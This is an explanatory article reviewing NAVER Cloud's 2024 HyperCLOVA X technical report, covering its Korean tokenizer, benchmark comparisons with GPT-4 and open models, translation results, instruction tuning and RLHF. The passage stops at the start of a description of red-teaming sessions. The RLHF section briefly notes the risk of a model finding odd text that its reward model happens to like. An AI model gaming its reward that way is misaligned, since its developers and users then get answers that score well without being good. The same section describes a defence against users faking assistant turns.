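# The HyperCLOVA X Technical Report of 2024: Its Claims and Reception

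## What is the HyperCLOVA X report, and how was the model built?

HyperCLOVA X is a family of large language models built mainly for Korean and English by NAVER Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the South Korean internet company NAVER. A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and people can use it to answer questions, translate or write code. NAVER Cloud's 44-page *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes the models' training, their test results and the company's safety work. It covers HCX-L, the larger and stronger model, and HCX-S, a lighter alternative. Both are closed models, so customers can use them only through NAVER's chat site and its developer platform, CLOVA Studio. They cannot download the weights, the learned numbers a model uses to compute its output, as anyone can with an open model such as Meta's LLaMA 2.

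NAVER runs South Korea's best-known search portal, along with blogs, online communities and a question-and-answer site, so it had a great deal of Korean text. In Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, a series on a European Union forum, NAVER Cloud dates its heavy investment in large models to autumn 2020. The first result was HyperCLOVA, the predecessor to HyperCLOVA X. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, with 82 billion parameters. Korean made up 97% of its training corpus, compared with less than 0.02% of GPT-3's by character count.

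NAVER's team submitted the report to the preprint server arXiv on 2 April 2024. NAVER's press announcement gives the release date as 3 April, probably because papers usually appear on arXiv a day after submission. A second version with a corrected author list followed on 13 April. AI-SCHOLAR's *Developed By NAVER! HyperCLOVA X, A Large-scale Language Model* reproduces the listing, which shows 100 names and a note that there are 296 more.

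Kang Min Yoo is the report's first author. In the contributions list, which sorts people by role, Yoo is the only person under "Research Lead" and is also listed under "Technical Writers". The author order seems to follow these roles, with Yoo ahead of the technical, engineering, product and safety leads, so first place probably reflects the position of research lead more than a personal share of the work. NAVER calls Yoo the leader responsible for the report, while Nako Sung directed the whole project. Yoo also co-authored the 2021 HyperCLOVA paper and KMMLU, a test of 35,030 multiple-choice questions from original Korean exams, which the team used to grade HyperCLOVA X. Three other people listed as technical writers share names with KMMLU authors.

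The team's main claims, all of them about the models available in early 2024, are these:

- HyperCLOVA X reasons in Korean better than any existing model, open or closed.
- In English it is on a par with capable models built around English.
- What it learned in Korean and English carries over to other languages, including translation between Korean and Japanese or Chinese, and training it to follow instructions in one of its two main languages helps in the other.
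- It meets strict safety guidelines.
- It can guide other countries and regions that want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or company builds and controls itself instead of relying on foreign suppliers.

### The training data

Training began with pretraining, the longest stage, in which a model learns to predict each next token in a large body of text and code. A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or part of a word, and the program that splits text into tokens is called the tokenizer. The model then went through instruction tuning, which uses example requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people prefer.

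NAVER's team split the pretraining data into three equal parts: Korean, "multilingual" text and program code. The multilingual part was mostly English but also included languages such as Japanese, German and French. The team later counts Japanese among the languages it did not target, but the model had already been trained on some Japanese text.

The Korean share of the training data fell from 97% in the 2021 model, HyperCLOVA, to about a third in HyperCLOVA X. The team presents this share as a large increase, and it is one relative to English-centred models, whose training data contains very little Korean. One plausible reason for the change is that HyperCLOVA translated poorly from Korean into English, which Kim and colleagues suspected was because only 2% of its corpus was English.

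The cleaning of the data followed common practice:

- The team dropped documents that were repetitive, very short or otherwise of low quality, and those with too much hate speech or advertising.
- It removed personal information such as phone numbers and email addresses. For an email address it kept the domain and replaced the part before the @ sign with a fixed pattern of characters.
- It gave extra weight to text rich in knowledge by showing the model such documents more often than their natural share.

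The report does not explain how the team decided that a document was "low quality" or "knowledge-containing". In the 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues described how they filtered for quality. They trained a classifier with encyclopedia articles as good examples and crawled web pages as bad ones, then discarded the documents it scored as poor. From NAVER's question-and-answer site, they kept only answers that the asker had accepted or that certified experts, such as doctors and lawyers, had written. NAVER may well have used something similar in 2024.

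### Architecture and training schedule

HyperCLOVA X is a transformer decoder, the design behind GPT-3 and most language models since. The model takes in the tokens so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. A mechanism called attention lets each token draw on information from the earlier ones. NAVER's team made several changes to the original 2017 transformer design, all of which other developers had already adopted.

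Rotary position embeddings encode a token's position by rotating its internal vectors through an angle that grows with that position. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the comparison depends on how far apart they are. The team chose this method to lengthen the context, the amount of text the model can process at once. Pre-normalization rescales the inputs to each layer, which makes training more stable. Grouped-query attention lets several parallel attention units share one store of information about past tokens, which saves memory on long texts.

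Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue a text from left to right. NAVER's team also wanted HyperCLOVA X to fill gaps, as a coding assistant must when a programmer's cursor is in the middle of a file. To do this, the team rearranged the documents without changing the model. They split a document into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, and fed the pieces to the model either as prefix, suffix, middle or as suffix, prefix, middle. Both orders put the middle last, so the model has the text on both sides as context when it generates the middle, and the task is still to predict the next token.

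The team used a context length of 4,096 tokens for the first 90% of training and 32,768 for the last 10%. Leaving the long texts to the end reduces computation. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so a text eight times as long needs about 64 times as many comparisons.

### Cutting Korean into tokens

The tokenizer is the part of HyperCLOVA X most specific to Korean. Korean is an agglutinative language, in which speakers build words by attaching particles and endings to a stem. The noun 학교 (*hakgyo*, "school") becomes 학교에 ("at school"), 학교는 ("school" as the topic of the sentence) or 학교를 ("school" as the object). The smallest meaningful pieces, here 학교 and the particles 에, 는 and 를, are called morphemes.

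Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which works by counting. It starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, 100,000 tokens in the case of HyperCLOVA X. A computer stores each Korean syllable as three bytes, so 학교에 starts out as nine separate units. If the sample contains enough Korean, the merging goes like this:

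1. Two merges for each syllable turn the nine bytes into 학 · 교 · 에.
2. 학 and 교 often stand together, so they merge: 학교 · 에.
3. If 학교에 is frequent enough, it merges again into a single token.

The last merge shortens the text but hides its structure. "School" and "at school" are now unrelated entries in the vocabulary, and the 에 in 집에 ("at home") no longer shares a token with the 에 in "at school". Merging by frequency can also split words in odd places. In *An Empirical Study of Tokenization Strategies for Various Korean NLP Tasks* (2020), Kyubyong Park and colleagues report that plain BPE produced the token 핑하 from 나랑 쇼핑하자 ("let's go shopping with me"), joining the end of the word "shopping" to the stem of the verb "do".

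NAVER's remedy, which it had already used in 2021, is to run a morpheme analyser first and let BPE merge only within the pieces. No token can then straddle two morphemes. *KLUE* (2021), a paper that introduced a set of Korean language tests, has a worked example with the sentence "Kyunghyun Cho is a prominent AI researcher":

| Method | Result | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BPE with a multilingual vocabulary | every syllable on its own, except in 명한, 연구 and 이다 | 17 |
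| BPE with a Korean vocabulary | 조경 · 현은 · 인공지능 · 분야의 · 저 · 명한 · 연구 · 자이 · 다 · . | 10 |
| Morphemes first, then BPE | 조경 · 현 · 은 · 인공지능 · 분야 · 의 · 저명 · 한 · 연구자 · 이다 · . | 11 |

With the Korean vocabulary alone, the tokenizer joins the topic particle 은 to the last syllable of Cho's given name. Splitting the text into morphemes first separates the particle but adds one token. So splitting by morphemes does not by itself reduce the number of tokens in Korean text, and if anything increases it slightly. Nearly all the reduction in tokens in this example comes from having Korean words in the vocabulary.

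The case for morphemes therefore depends on how well the resulting model works, which Kim and colleagues tested. They trained versions of HyperCLOVA with 1.3 billion parameters and different tokenizers, then tested them few-shot, with some solved examples in the prompt (a zero-shot test has none). On sorting news headlines by topic, the morpheme-aware version scored 58.7 and the version with plain byte-level BPE scored 48.3. On a reading test, the morpheme-aware version gave the exact answer 55.3% of the time, against 51.3% for the other. It did worse at translating Korean into English, scoring 3.8 against 4.6 on a 100-point scale, though both scores are too low to mean much. This is decent evidence for the method, but the models were small and their training data was almost entirely Korean. The 2024 report has no comparison of this kind for HyperCLOVA X.

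What it has is a measurement of length. NAVER's team took 1,000 documents each in Korean, English, Japanese and program code, ran them through four tokenizers of the time and averaged the number of tokens per document:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Korean | English | Japanese | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyperCLOVA X | 100,000 | 676 | 1,358 | 1,009 | 2,804 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 100,000 | 1,420 | 1,325 | 1,262 | 2,384 |
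| Gemma (Google) | 256,000 | 1,019 | 1,354 | 717 | 2,915 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 32,000 | 2,079 | 1,552 | 1,404 | 3,265 |

NAVER's tokenizer needs fewer tokens for Korean text than the others do. A context of 32,768 tokens holds about 48 average Korean documents with NAVER's tokenizer, 32 with Gemma's, 23 with GPT-4's and just under 16 with LLaMA's. The number of tokens also affects price and speed, because developers usually pay by the token and a model needs a round of computation for every token it writes.

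NAVER Cloud had made much of this cost. The opening part of Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X* cites an experiment in which Korean cost 347% more than English to process with GPT-4, or about four and a half times as much. Moon and So (2024), in *Korean Penalty of Large Language Models Derived by the Tokenizer*, found a smaller penalty: four models, GPT-4 among them, needed up to three times as many tokens for Korean as for English. (NAVER's table cannot settle this, because its Korean and English documents are different texts.)

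HyperCLOVA X compares less well in the table outside Korean. GPT-4's tokenizer used about 2% fewer tokens on English and 15% fewer on code, with a vocabulary of the same size. Gemma's used 29% fewer on Japanese, helped by a vocabulary two and a half times as large. The team correctly notes that HyperCLOVA X uses the fewest tokens on average, but Korean makes up a quarter of that average. Without Korean, HyperCLOVA X ranks third of the four, behind GPT-4 and Gemma. This is roughly as expected, since a vocabulary has limited room and every Korean entry displaces something else. It looks like a sensible tradeoff for a company whose customers mostly write Korean.

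The comparison with GPT-4 was soon out of date. In May 2024, six weeks after the report, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new tokenizer that has about twice as many entries. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* shows small savings for European languages; an English greeting went from 27 tokens to 24. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) provides an indirect check for Korean. It describes adding about 19,000 Korean tokens to GPT-4o's tokenizer, after which each token covered 12.6% more Korean text, equivalent to using about 11% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer therefore still had room to improve in Korean, but apparently much less than GPT-4's, which had needed 2.1 times as many tokens as NAVER's. The two figures come from different texts and different Korean vocabularies, so they give only a rough idea of how far the gap closed.

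Later work by other teams also supports building a tokenizer for Korean. The bilingual tokenizers in *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean-English model, compressed Korean far better than those of GPT-4 and LLaMA. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), published almost two years after NAVER's report, describes another Korean model whose new tokenizer averages 527 tokens on general Korean samples, compared with 812 and 906 for the two rival tokenizers.

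### What NAVER did not disclose

The report lacks details needed to repeat NAVER's work. The team doesn't disclose either model's parameter count, the number of training tokens, the computing power used or the sources of the pretraining text. It also doesn't specify whether "a third Korean" means a third of the documents, bytes or tokens. These are quite different amounts because the tokenizer needs so few tokens for Korean.

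The 2021 paper gave nearly all of these details. Kim and colleagues listed eight model sizes, from 137 million to 82 billion parameters, with the number of layers and the learning rate for each. Of their 561.8 billion training tokens, they reported that 49% came from blogs, 15% from online communities, 13% from news and 5% from NAVER's question-and-answer site, with smaller amounts from comments and other collections. They used a cluster with 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips and said that training the largest model on 150 billion tokens took 13.4 days. Using the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, outsiders can estimate that this run took about 7 × 10²² operations, but they can't make such an estimate for HCX-L.

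It is unclear whether HyperCLOVA X was trained on more Korean than its predecessor, whose 2021 corpus held about 545 billion Korean tokens. If Korean made up a third of the new corpus, the corpus would need roughly 1.6 trillion tokens in total to match that amount. That size is plausible for 2024, when some open models had been trained on more, but the report neither confirms it nor rules it out.

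OpenAI had also withheld these facts about GPT-4 a year earlier, and by 2024 such secrecy was normal for closed commercial models. This secrecy still limits what the report can prove. When HCX-L beats an open model with 70 billion parameters, nobody outside NAVER can tell whether the cause is better Korean data or a bigger model. Outsiders also can't check whether the training text included test questions, or whether NAVER had the right to use all of it. NAVER later became more open about model size, including the parameter count in the title of a successor's report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026).

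## How did the model compare with others in Korean, English and translation?

In early 2024, HCX-L, the larger HyperCLOVA X model, scored far higher in Korean than every open model NAVER's team tested. In English it matched LLaMA 2 70b, the largest of those open models, but was well behind GPT-4. The team's claim that HCX-L was on par with GPT-4 overall rests on only four tests. Newer models have since far surpassed all of these scores.

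### The rivals and the tests

The main comparison in the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* covers 13 open models. (The number in a model's name gives its parameters in billions.)

- Five are general models: LLaMA 2 in three sizes, which is mainly for English, and Falcon in two, which is for European languages.
- Three are versions of Polyglot-Ko, whose developers trained it on Korean from scratch.
- The other five started from an existing model. SOLAR 10.7b began with the weights of the French model Mistral, and EEVE 10.8b is SOLAR with a better Korean vocabulary and more training. KORani 13b and two Korean versions of LLaMA 2 complete the list.

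Most of the tests are multiple-choice. Such tests are often scored by the probability a model assigns to the wording of each answer, one at a time, but small changes to the prompt can then change the result a lot. NAVER's team instead showed each model the question with all its options and ignored any output that wasn't one of them. This doesn't seem to have lowered the rivals' scores. LLaMA 2 70b scored 69.27 on MMLU, an English test of 57 subjects, slightly more than the 68.9 that Meta had reported. The team also used the better score from each rival's base and chat versions in each category.

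A bigger problem is that outsiders could not rerun four of the Korean tests because they were in-house: KoBigBench (general knowledge and reasoning), K-HumanEval (coding), Ko-MT-Bench (chat) and KoIF (following instructions).

### Korean

The Korean average combines three tests: KMMLU, which is the hardest, HAE-RAE Bench and KoBigBench. Most KMMLU questions come from Korean licence exams, some of which are open only to people with nine years' experience in the trade (Son, Lee and colleagues, *KMMLU*, 2024). Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Human candidates averaged 62.6% where data existed. Most of the licence exams require 80% to pass, according to the conference version of *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025). HAE-RAE Bench is much smaller, with 1,538 questions on Korean vocabulary, history, general knowledge and reading.

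These are the early-2024 results for NAVER's two models and the three strongest rivals. The overall figure also counts a harmlessness score.

| Model | Korean | English | Common sense | Facts | Maths | Code | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCX-L | 72.07 | 58.25 | 87.26 | 56.83 | 50.91 | 46.10 | 62.68 |
| EEVE 10.8b | 60.10 | 54.62 | 85.20 | 59.22 | 39.80 | 33.54 | 56.21 |
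| SOLAR 10.7b | 54.47 | 55.24 | 84.33 | 49.24 | 41.71 | 30.06 | 53.62 |
| LLaMA 2 70b | 48.92 | 58.33 | 79.09 | 54.96 | 41.72 | 28.28 | 53.12 |
| HCX-S | 61.73 | 47.08 | 76.56 | 46.88 | 39.04 | 37.71 | 53.01 |

HCX-L's average score in Korean is 12 points higher than EEVE's. Without KoBigBench, NAVER's private test, HCX-L still leads by 10.5 points, with an average of 68.8 to EEVE's 58.3.

The size of HCX-L's lead in Korean depends somewhat on the choice of rivals. Son and colleagues had tested Qwen-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and it scored 50.83 on KMMLU, compared with 53.40 for HCX-L and 43.36 for EEVE. The best open model was therefore under three points behind HCX-L on this test, while NAVER's table suggests it was ten points behind. The NAVER team knew about the Qwen family, since it used a small Qwen model in its safety tests. How Qwen-72B would have done on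 the other two Korean tests is unknown, but HAE-RAE Bench might have suited it less because that test depends more on Korean vocabulary.

The results for HCX-S are less impressive, at 3.2 points behind EEVE overall. It was slightly ahead in Korean and about four points ahead in code, but behind in English, common sense, facts and maths. Anyone could download EEVE, while HCX-S was available only through NAVER's service. The size of HCX-S was undisclosed, so it may not even have been smaller than EEVE.

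In the chat tests, LLaMA 2 70b answered about 98% of the Korean questions in English, a practical problem that the averages don't show. HCX-L scored 76.30 on Ko-MT-Bench, where another language model grades the answers, compared with 66.70 for EEVE and 58.30 for LLaMA 2 70b. NAVER's team had told the grader to deduct points for answers in the wrong language, which seems reasonable for a product that Koreans will use. HCX-L also led on the English original, MT-Bench, but by a smaller margin, scoring 80.30 to SOLAR's 78.50.

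### English, maths, code and trivia

The English average combines MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (23 tasks that earlier models found difficult) and AGIEval, which uses real exams such as those for college entrance. HCX-L scored 58.25 and LLaMA 2 70b 58.33, so the claim to be on a par with capable English-centred models holds for this one. But LLaMA 2 dated from 2023 and was no longer a demanding standard for English by April 2024. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, HCX-L's MMLU score rose from 67.98 to 69.78, while LLaMA 2 70b's fell from 69.27 to 66.65. With ten attempts at each question, HCX-L reached 70.79.

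The team describes its maths and coding results more favourably than its tables support. It states that HyperCLOVA X "outperforms all other models across all benchmarks" in coding. That is true of HCX-L on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions: it solved 55.49% on the first try, compared with 39.02% for EEVE. It also led by 16 points on the Korean version. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, HCX-L scored 33.41, below LLaMA 2 70b at 34.22. The claim is true only if "HyperCLOVA X" means whichever of the two models did better, because the smaller model, HCX-S, had the top MBPP score at 42.40. The team doesn't explain why HCX-S scored nine points higher than HCX-L.

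In maths, HCX-L was far ahead on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 81.65 against 66.79 for EEVE. On the harder MATH test, it scored 20.16, while SOLAR scored 23.00. The team correctly noted that most rivals struggled to pass 15% and that its own models did not, but left out that SOLAR had beaten both of its models.

HyperCLOVA X did worst on English-language trivia. The team acknowledges this and attributes it to a lack of knowledge of Western culture. On Natural Questions, which is drawn from real searches, HCX-L scored 24.07, below both LLaMA 2 70b (37.09) and LLaMA 2 7b (25.79). HCX-S scored 12.44, the lowest in the table. On TriviaQA, HCX-L was 12 points behind LLaMA 2 70b. These results are why EEVE leads the "Facts" column.

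The pattern reverses for facts about Korea. On CLIcK questions about Korean politics, tradition and popular culture, HCX-L scored 83.29, against 73.78 for EEVE and 68.01 for LLaMA 2 70b. NAVER's team suggests that EEVE and KORani kept more Western knowledge because they were built from English-centred models. This is plausible and fits HyperCLOVA X's training mix, which was less than a third English. EEVE beat HCX-L by about 11 points on Natural Questions and 9 on TriviaQA, roughly as much as it trailed on CLIcK. This suggests that adapting a good English model to Korean, as EEVE did, was a serious alternative to training one from the start.

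### Was it on par with GPT-4?

NAVER's team also compared its models with three closed ones: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a commercial version of SOLAR. It used only four tests, two in Korean and two in English, and concluded that HyperCLOVA X was "on par with GPT-4" for people who use both languages. The table below gives those early-2024 results and adds KMMLU results from Son and colleagues.

| Test | HCX-L | GPT-4 |
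| --- | --- | --- |
| HAE-RAE Bench (Korean) | 84.14 | 65.60 |
| KoBigBench (Korean) | 78.68 | 78.38 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (English) | 53.51 | 64.26 |
| AGIEval (English) | 53.25 | 60.00 |
| NAVER's average of these four | 67.39 | 67.06 |
| KMMLU (Korean), not in NAVER's comparison | 53.40 | 59.95 |

HCX-L and GPT-4 had almost equal averages, but GPT-4 led by nearly nine points in English (62.13 to 53.38) and HCX-L by more than nine in Korean (81.41 to 71.99). Almost all of the Korean lead came from HAE-RAE Bench, since the models tied on KoBigBench.

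HCX-L's lead over GPT-4 on HAE-RAE Bench came mostly from vocabulary. HCX-L was ahead by 44 points on loan words, 43 on standard terminology and 29 on rare words, compared with 14 on history. GPT-4 was slightly better on general knowledge. The team describes a significant lead in every other category, but the two models were level on reading comprehension (81.43 to 81.21). Oddly, GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5 on loan words (38.46 to 55.62) and standard terminology. GPT-4 may have known less of this vocabulary, but part of the gap could come from how it handled the question format.

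Adding KMMLU puts GPT-4 ahead overall, although HCX-L still leads in Korean. The Korean averages become 72.07 for HCX-L and 67.98 for GPT-4, a gap of four points instead of nine. Averaging those with the English scores, as NAVER's team did, gives about 65.1 for GPT-4 and 62.7 for HCX-L. This is a recalculation from the two papers' figures, and neither team published it. Weighting all five tests equally narrows GPT-4's lead to 65.6 against 64.6.

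The team attributes the short list to "some API constraints", meaning limits on its access to the closed models through their owners' services. Those limits may explain why it ran so few tests itself, but they don't fully explain why it left out KMMLU. The team took scores for some of the open models, such as LLaMA 2 70b, straight from Son and colleagues' paper, which also had a score for GPT-4. Kang Min Yoo was an author of both that paper and the HyperCLOVA X report. A better reason would be that the versions differ, since Son and colleagues tested the GPT-4 of June 2023, while NAVER's team used a preview from January 2024. This difference also makes the recalculation only approximate. The GPT-4 comparison leaves out MMLU too, though the team had run it on its own models.

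"On par" is therefore generous. HCX-L knew Korean words and history better than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 was better at English reasoning and at most expert subjects in Korean. The broader claim, that no existing model could match HyperCLOVA X's reasoning in Korean, has less support still. The tie on KoBigBench and the loss on KMMLU both count against it, and the team did not test Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. (Son and colleagues did test Gemini Pro on KMMLU, where it scored 50.18, about three points below HCX-L.)

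### Questions that need knowledge of Korea

NAVER's team cited one result from the KMMLU paper in its comparison with GPT-4. Son and colleagues picked out 645 questions that need specifically Korean knowledge, such as the building code or the history of the land register. HyperCLOVA X scored 55.21 on these and GPT-4 scored 54.89. The difference of about two questions is far too small to show that either model was better.

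HyperCLOVA X lost its lead in June 2024, when Son and colleagues enlarged the set to 1,305 questions and GPT-4 scored 51.21 to its 50.00. This difference is also too small to mean much. HyperCLOVA X was still better on questions about history and social norms (47.90 to 41.57), while GPT-4 was slightly better on those about law and government.

Comparing each model's score on the full test with its score on the Korean questions is more informative. GPT-4's score fell by 8.7 points and HyperCLOVA X's by 3.4. So HyperCLOVA X had a relative advantage on Korean matters, but GPT-4's greater general ability offset it. The results by subject look similar. GPT-4 led in 40 of the 45 subjects and tied in taxation. HyperCLOVA X led clearly only in patents (52 to 43) and Korean history (42 to 35), and by a point or less in health and law.

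Son and colleagues also found a result that favours HyperCLOVA X. When the models reasoned step by step on 4,104 hard questions, HyperCLOVA X's score rose from 17.06% to 27.11%, while the January 2024 version of GPT-4 fell from 30.52% to 25.28%, mainly because it did badly in the humanities and social sciences. They concluded that foreign models had trouble producing reliable explanations in Korean. However, they had chosen questions that at least one of four models, including HyperCLOVA X, got wrong. HyperCLOVA X's starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the rise probably just reflects this selection. Both final scores are also close to guessing.

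Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found faults in KMMLU itself in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, a study for LG AI Research, which builds competing Korean models. They had GPT-4o check every question and found errors in 7.66% of them, such as wording that gives away the answer or a question with no clear answer. About 5.4% of the test questions were duplicates, and a similar share overlapped with KMMLU's own training set. They also found 1.88% of the data in a large public collection of web text, where a model could have seen it during pretraining.

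These faults matter little for the overall comparison. Hong and colleagues made KMMLU-Redux, a cleaned and harder set of 2,587 questions, and the models they tested kept almost exactly the same order on it (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order). GPT-4's lead of 6.6 points on the full test is therefore probably real. The faults matter much more for the 645 Korea-specific questions in the original test, where HyperCLOVA X led by two questions. If errors are as common there as elsewhere, about 49 of the 645 are faulty.

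Because NAVER keeps its training data secret, Son and colleagues could only look for indirect signs that HyperCLOVA X had been trained on some of the questions. They sampled 2,000 questions, gave HyperCLOVA X and GPT-4 the beginning of each, and checked whether the models continued with the exact words of the original. Both rarely did. HyperCLOVA X did so somewhat more often, with 69 close matches on three-word sequences to GPT-4's 21, and in a few cases it reproduced text that was not in the prompt. Son and colleagues think its training data probably included parts of some exams from the web. That seems likely, given how much Korean web text it was trained on, but there were too few matches for this to have changed its score much.

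By July 2025, the KMMLU scores of early 2024 were out of date. OpenAI's o1 scored 81.14 on the harder KMMLU-Redux, and LG's open model EXAONE 4.0 scored 72.71.

### Other Asian languages

NAVER's team tested whether HyperCLOVA X could reason in languages it hadn't been built for, using XNLI and X-CSQA. In XNLI, the model must decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. X-CSQA consists of common-sense questions. The team focused on Arabic, Hindi, Urdu, Vietnamese and Chinese in both tests, plus Thai in XNLI and Japanese in X-CSQA.

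In these early-2024 results, HCX-L came first in every language except Chinese, where SOLAR beat it on both tests. On XNLI, HCX-L averaged 61.1% across the six Asian languages and SOLAR averaged 57.6%. The published averages are closer, at 62.2% and 61.6%, but they seem to include other languages. On X-CSQA, HCX-L averaged 47.9% and SOLAR 43.6%. HCX-L's X-CSQA scores ranged from 56.4% in Vietnamese to 32.1% in Urdu. It had scored 91.73% on the English test of the same kind, though with the help of solved examples.

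The team takes this as evidence that skill in Korean and English carries over to other Asian languages. That may be true, but these tests can't show it. HCX-L's pretraining data included some Japanese and may have included others of these languages too. HCX-L may also be much larger than SOLAR. A fairer test would be to train two versions, one of them on only Korean, English and code, and compare them.

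### Translation

For translation, the team used sentences from a public test set, FLORES+, and gave each model one example first. It scored the results with xCOMET, a program that rates translations and agrees with human judges better than most such programs do. No human judges took part. The scores, again from early 2024, are out of 100:

| Direction | HCX-L | GPT-4 | Google's translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
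| English to Korean | 93.84 | 88.97 | 89.05 |
| Korean to English | 95.23 | 95.32 | 94.64 |
| Japanese to Korean | 90.26 | 90.20 | 83.25 |
| Korean to Japanese | 90.09 | 89.03 | 82.87 |
| Chinese to Korean | 88.75 | 88.80 | 86.15 |
| Korean to Chinese | 77.01 | 83.84 | 85.45 |

HCX-L beat Google's translator in five of the six directions, including by seven points in both directions involving Japanese, which is a strong result for a general model against a dedicated service. HCX-L's only large win over GPT-4 was from English into Korean, probably the direction that matters most to NAVER's customers. The two models were within about a point in four other directions, and their averages across all six were 89.2 for HCX-L and 89.4 for GPT-4.

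The exception is Korean to Chinese, where HCX-L was almost seven points behind GPT-4 and more than eight behind Google. The team acknowledges this next to its table, but its introduction still claims state-of-the-art translation between Korean and languages "such as Japanese and Chinese". For Chinese, that claim is fair only for translation into Korean. HCX-L was evidently much better at processing Chinese than at generating it, as one might expect of a model trained on little Chinese text. HCX-S had the same weakness in both Japanese and Chinese. It scored 87.90 from Japanese into Korean but 66.39 the other way, and 85.30 from Chinese into Korean but 68.23 the other way.

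## How was it trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and how well did that work?

NAVER's team turned the pretrained model into an assistant through instruction tuning and then RLHF, and used both to teach it what to refuse. In safety tests in early 2024, NAVER's own raters judged the smaller HyperCLOVA X model, HCX-S, as safe as GPT-4 and the larger one, HCX-L, less safe than either. HCX-L scores higher than HCX-S on the team's published "harmlessness" measure, but that measure mostly tests truthfulness.

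### Instruction tuning

The training examples for this stage are conversations. The task is still to predict the next token, but only errors in the assistant's turns count, so the model learns to write answers rather than imitate the user. Special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. If a user types a marker, the system treats it as ordinary text, which stops people from faking an assistant's turn. The team does not disclose how many examples it used.

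The HyperCLOVA X Technical Report tested how much of the tuning data needs to be in Korean. It used two public English datasets, OpenOrca (10,000 examples) and LIMA (1,000), along with Korean translations of both, and tuned HCX-S on 15 mixes of equal size, ranging from all English to all Korean. It scored the OpenOrca results with Rouge-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Translating 50 of the 10,000 examples into Korean raised the Korean score by nearly 13 points.

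Part of that jump may come from the model switching to Korean. A model tuned only on English may answer Korean questions in English, and such an answer shares almost no words with a Korean reference answer. Fifty examples could be enough to fix this without improving the answers in any other way.

The result agrees with other work. The team modelled its experiment on *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), which reports that adding 40 multilingual examples to an English tuning set substantially improved instruction-following in other languages. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* that, for the same computing budget, tuning one model on several languages worked at least as well as tuning a separate model for each.

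A second experiment is less favourable to the claim that tuning in one language helps in the other. The team tuned four models on LIMA and defined a score for training in language X and testing in language Y:

score(X→Y) = performance on Y after tuning in X ÷ performance on Y after tuning in Y

A score of 1 would mean that nothing was lost by tuning in the other language. However, the team had a language model pick the better of two answers, so the scores are probably shares of wins, with 0.5 as a tie. HCX-L scored 0.31 when tuned in English and tested in Korean, and 0.23 when tuned in Korean and tested in English. Tuning on both languages gave 0.44 in Korean and 0.37 in English. All four scores are below 0.5, so tuning only in the test language worked best here, whereas a mixture worked best in the Rouge-L tests.

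HCX-L still had the best average of the four models, at 0.34. The English-centred Mistral 7B did very badly in English after tuning in Korean (0.01). But Yi-Ko-6B, a small bilingual model, did better than HCX-L when tuned in English and tested in Korean, scoring 0.44. Some skill carries over between languages, but much less than the team suggests when it says its models keep their performance whatever the language mix.

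### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF has two main steps. The first is to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number, r, for how good the answer is. The team started from the instruction-tuned model and replaced its output layer with one that produces this number. For each pair of answers that people had compared, training minimises the loss

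−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The σ term is the reward model's estimated probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. If both answers get the same reward, this probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13, while if it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. The team made only one pass through the data because the reward model began to overfit after that.

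In the second step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps. The danger is that the assistant finds odd text that the reward model happens to like. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the instruction-tuned model. In the usual form, the assistant is trained on

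r(answer) − 0.04 × log(p_new(answer) / p_tuned(answer)),

where the two p's are the probabilities that the new and the instruction-tuned model give to the answer. An answer that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.18 points. The team also rescaled and capped the rewards, since data from different products had produced quite different ranges.

RLHF had two familiar side effects. Answers grew longer, so the team gathered more human feedback on models that produced overly long answers, and stopped training early when a model did badly on instructions that limited length or format. Some answers also repeated themselves, so the team added "unlikelihood training", which directly lowers the probability of repeated sequences. The report says this method is effective and requires little computation, but gives no measurements. It also doesn't compare the model's safety before and after RLHF,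 so RLHF's contribution to safety is unknown.

### What the model should refuse, and where the safety data came from

The HyperCLOVA X Ethics Principles forbid nine categories of content:

- hate and harassment
- stereotypes and biases about people or groups
- harmful content, such as advice on crime, violence or sexual material
- self-anthropomorphism, meaning claims to a human persona, emotions or relationships that could lead users to mistake the model for a person
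- subjectivity, such as biased opinions on politics, religion or gender conflicts
- copyright infringement
- private information
- misinformation
- specialised advice, such as medical, legal or financial advice, that could harm users

To collect training data on these, NAVER used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* dates NAVER's red team to the first half of 2021. Each session went as follows:

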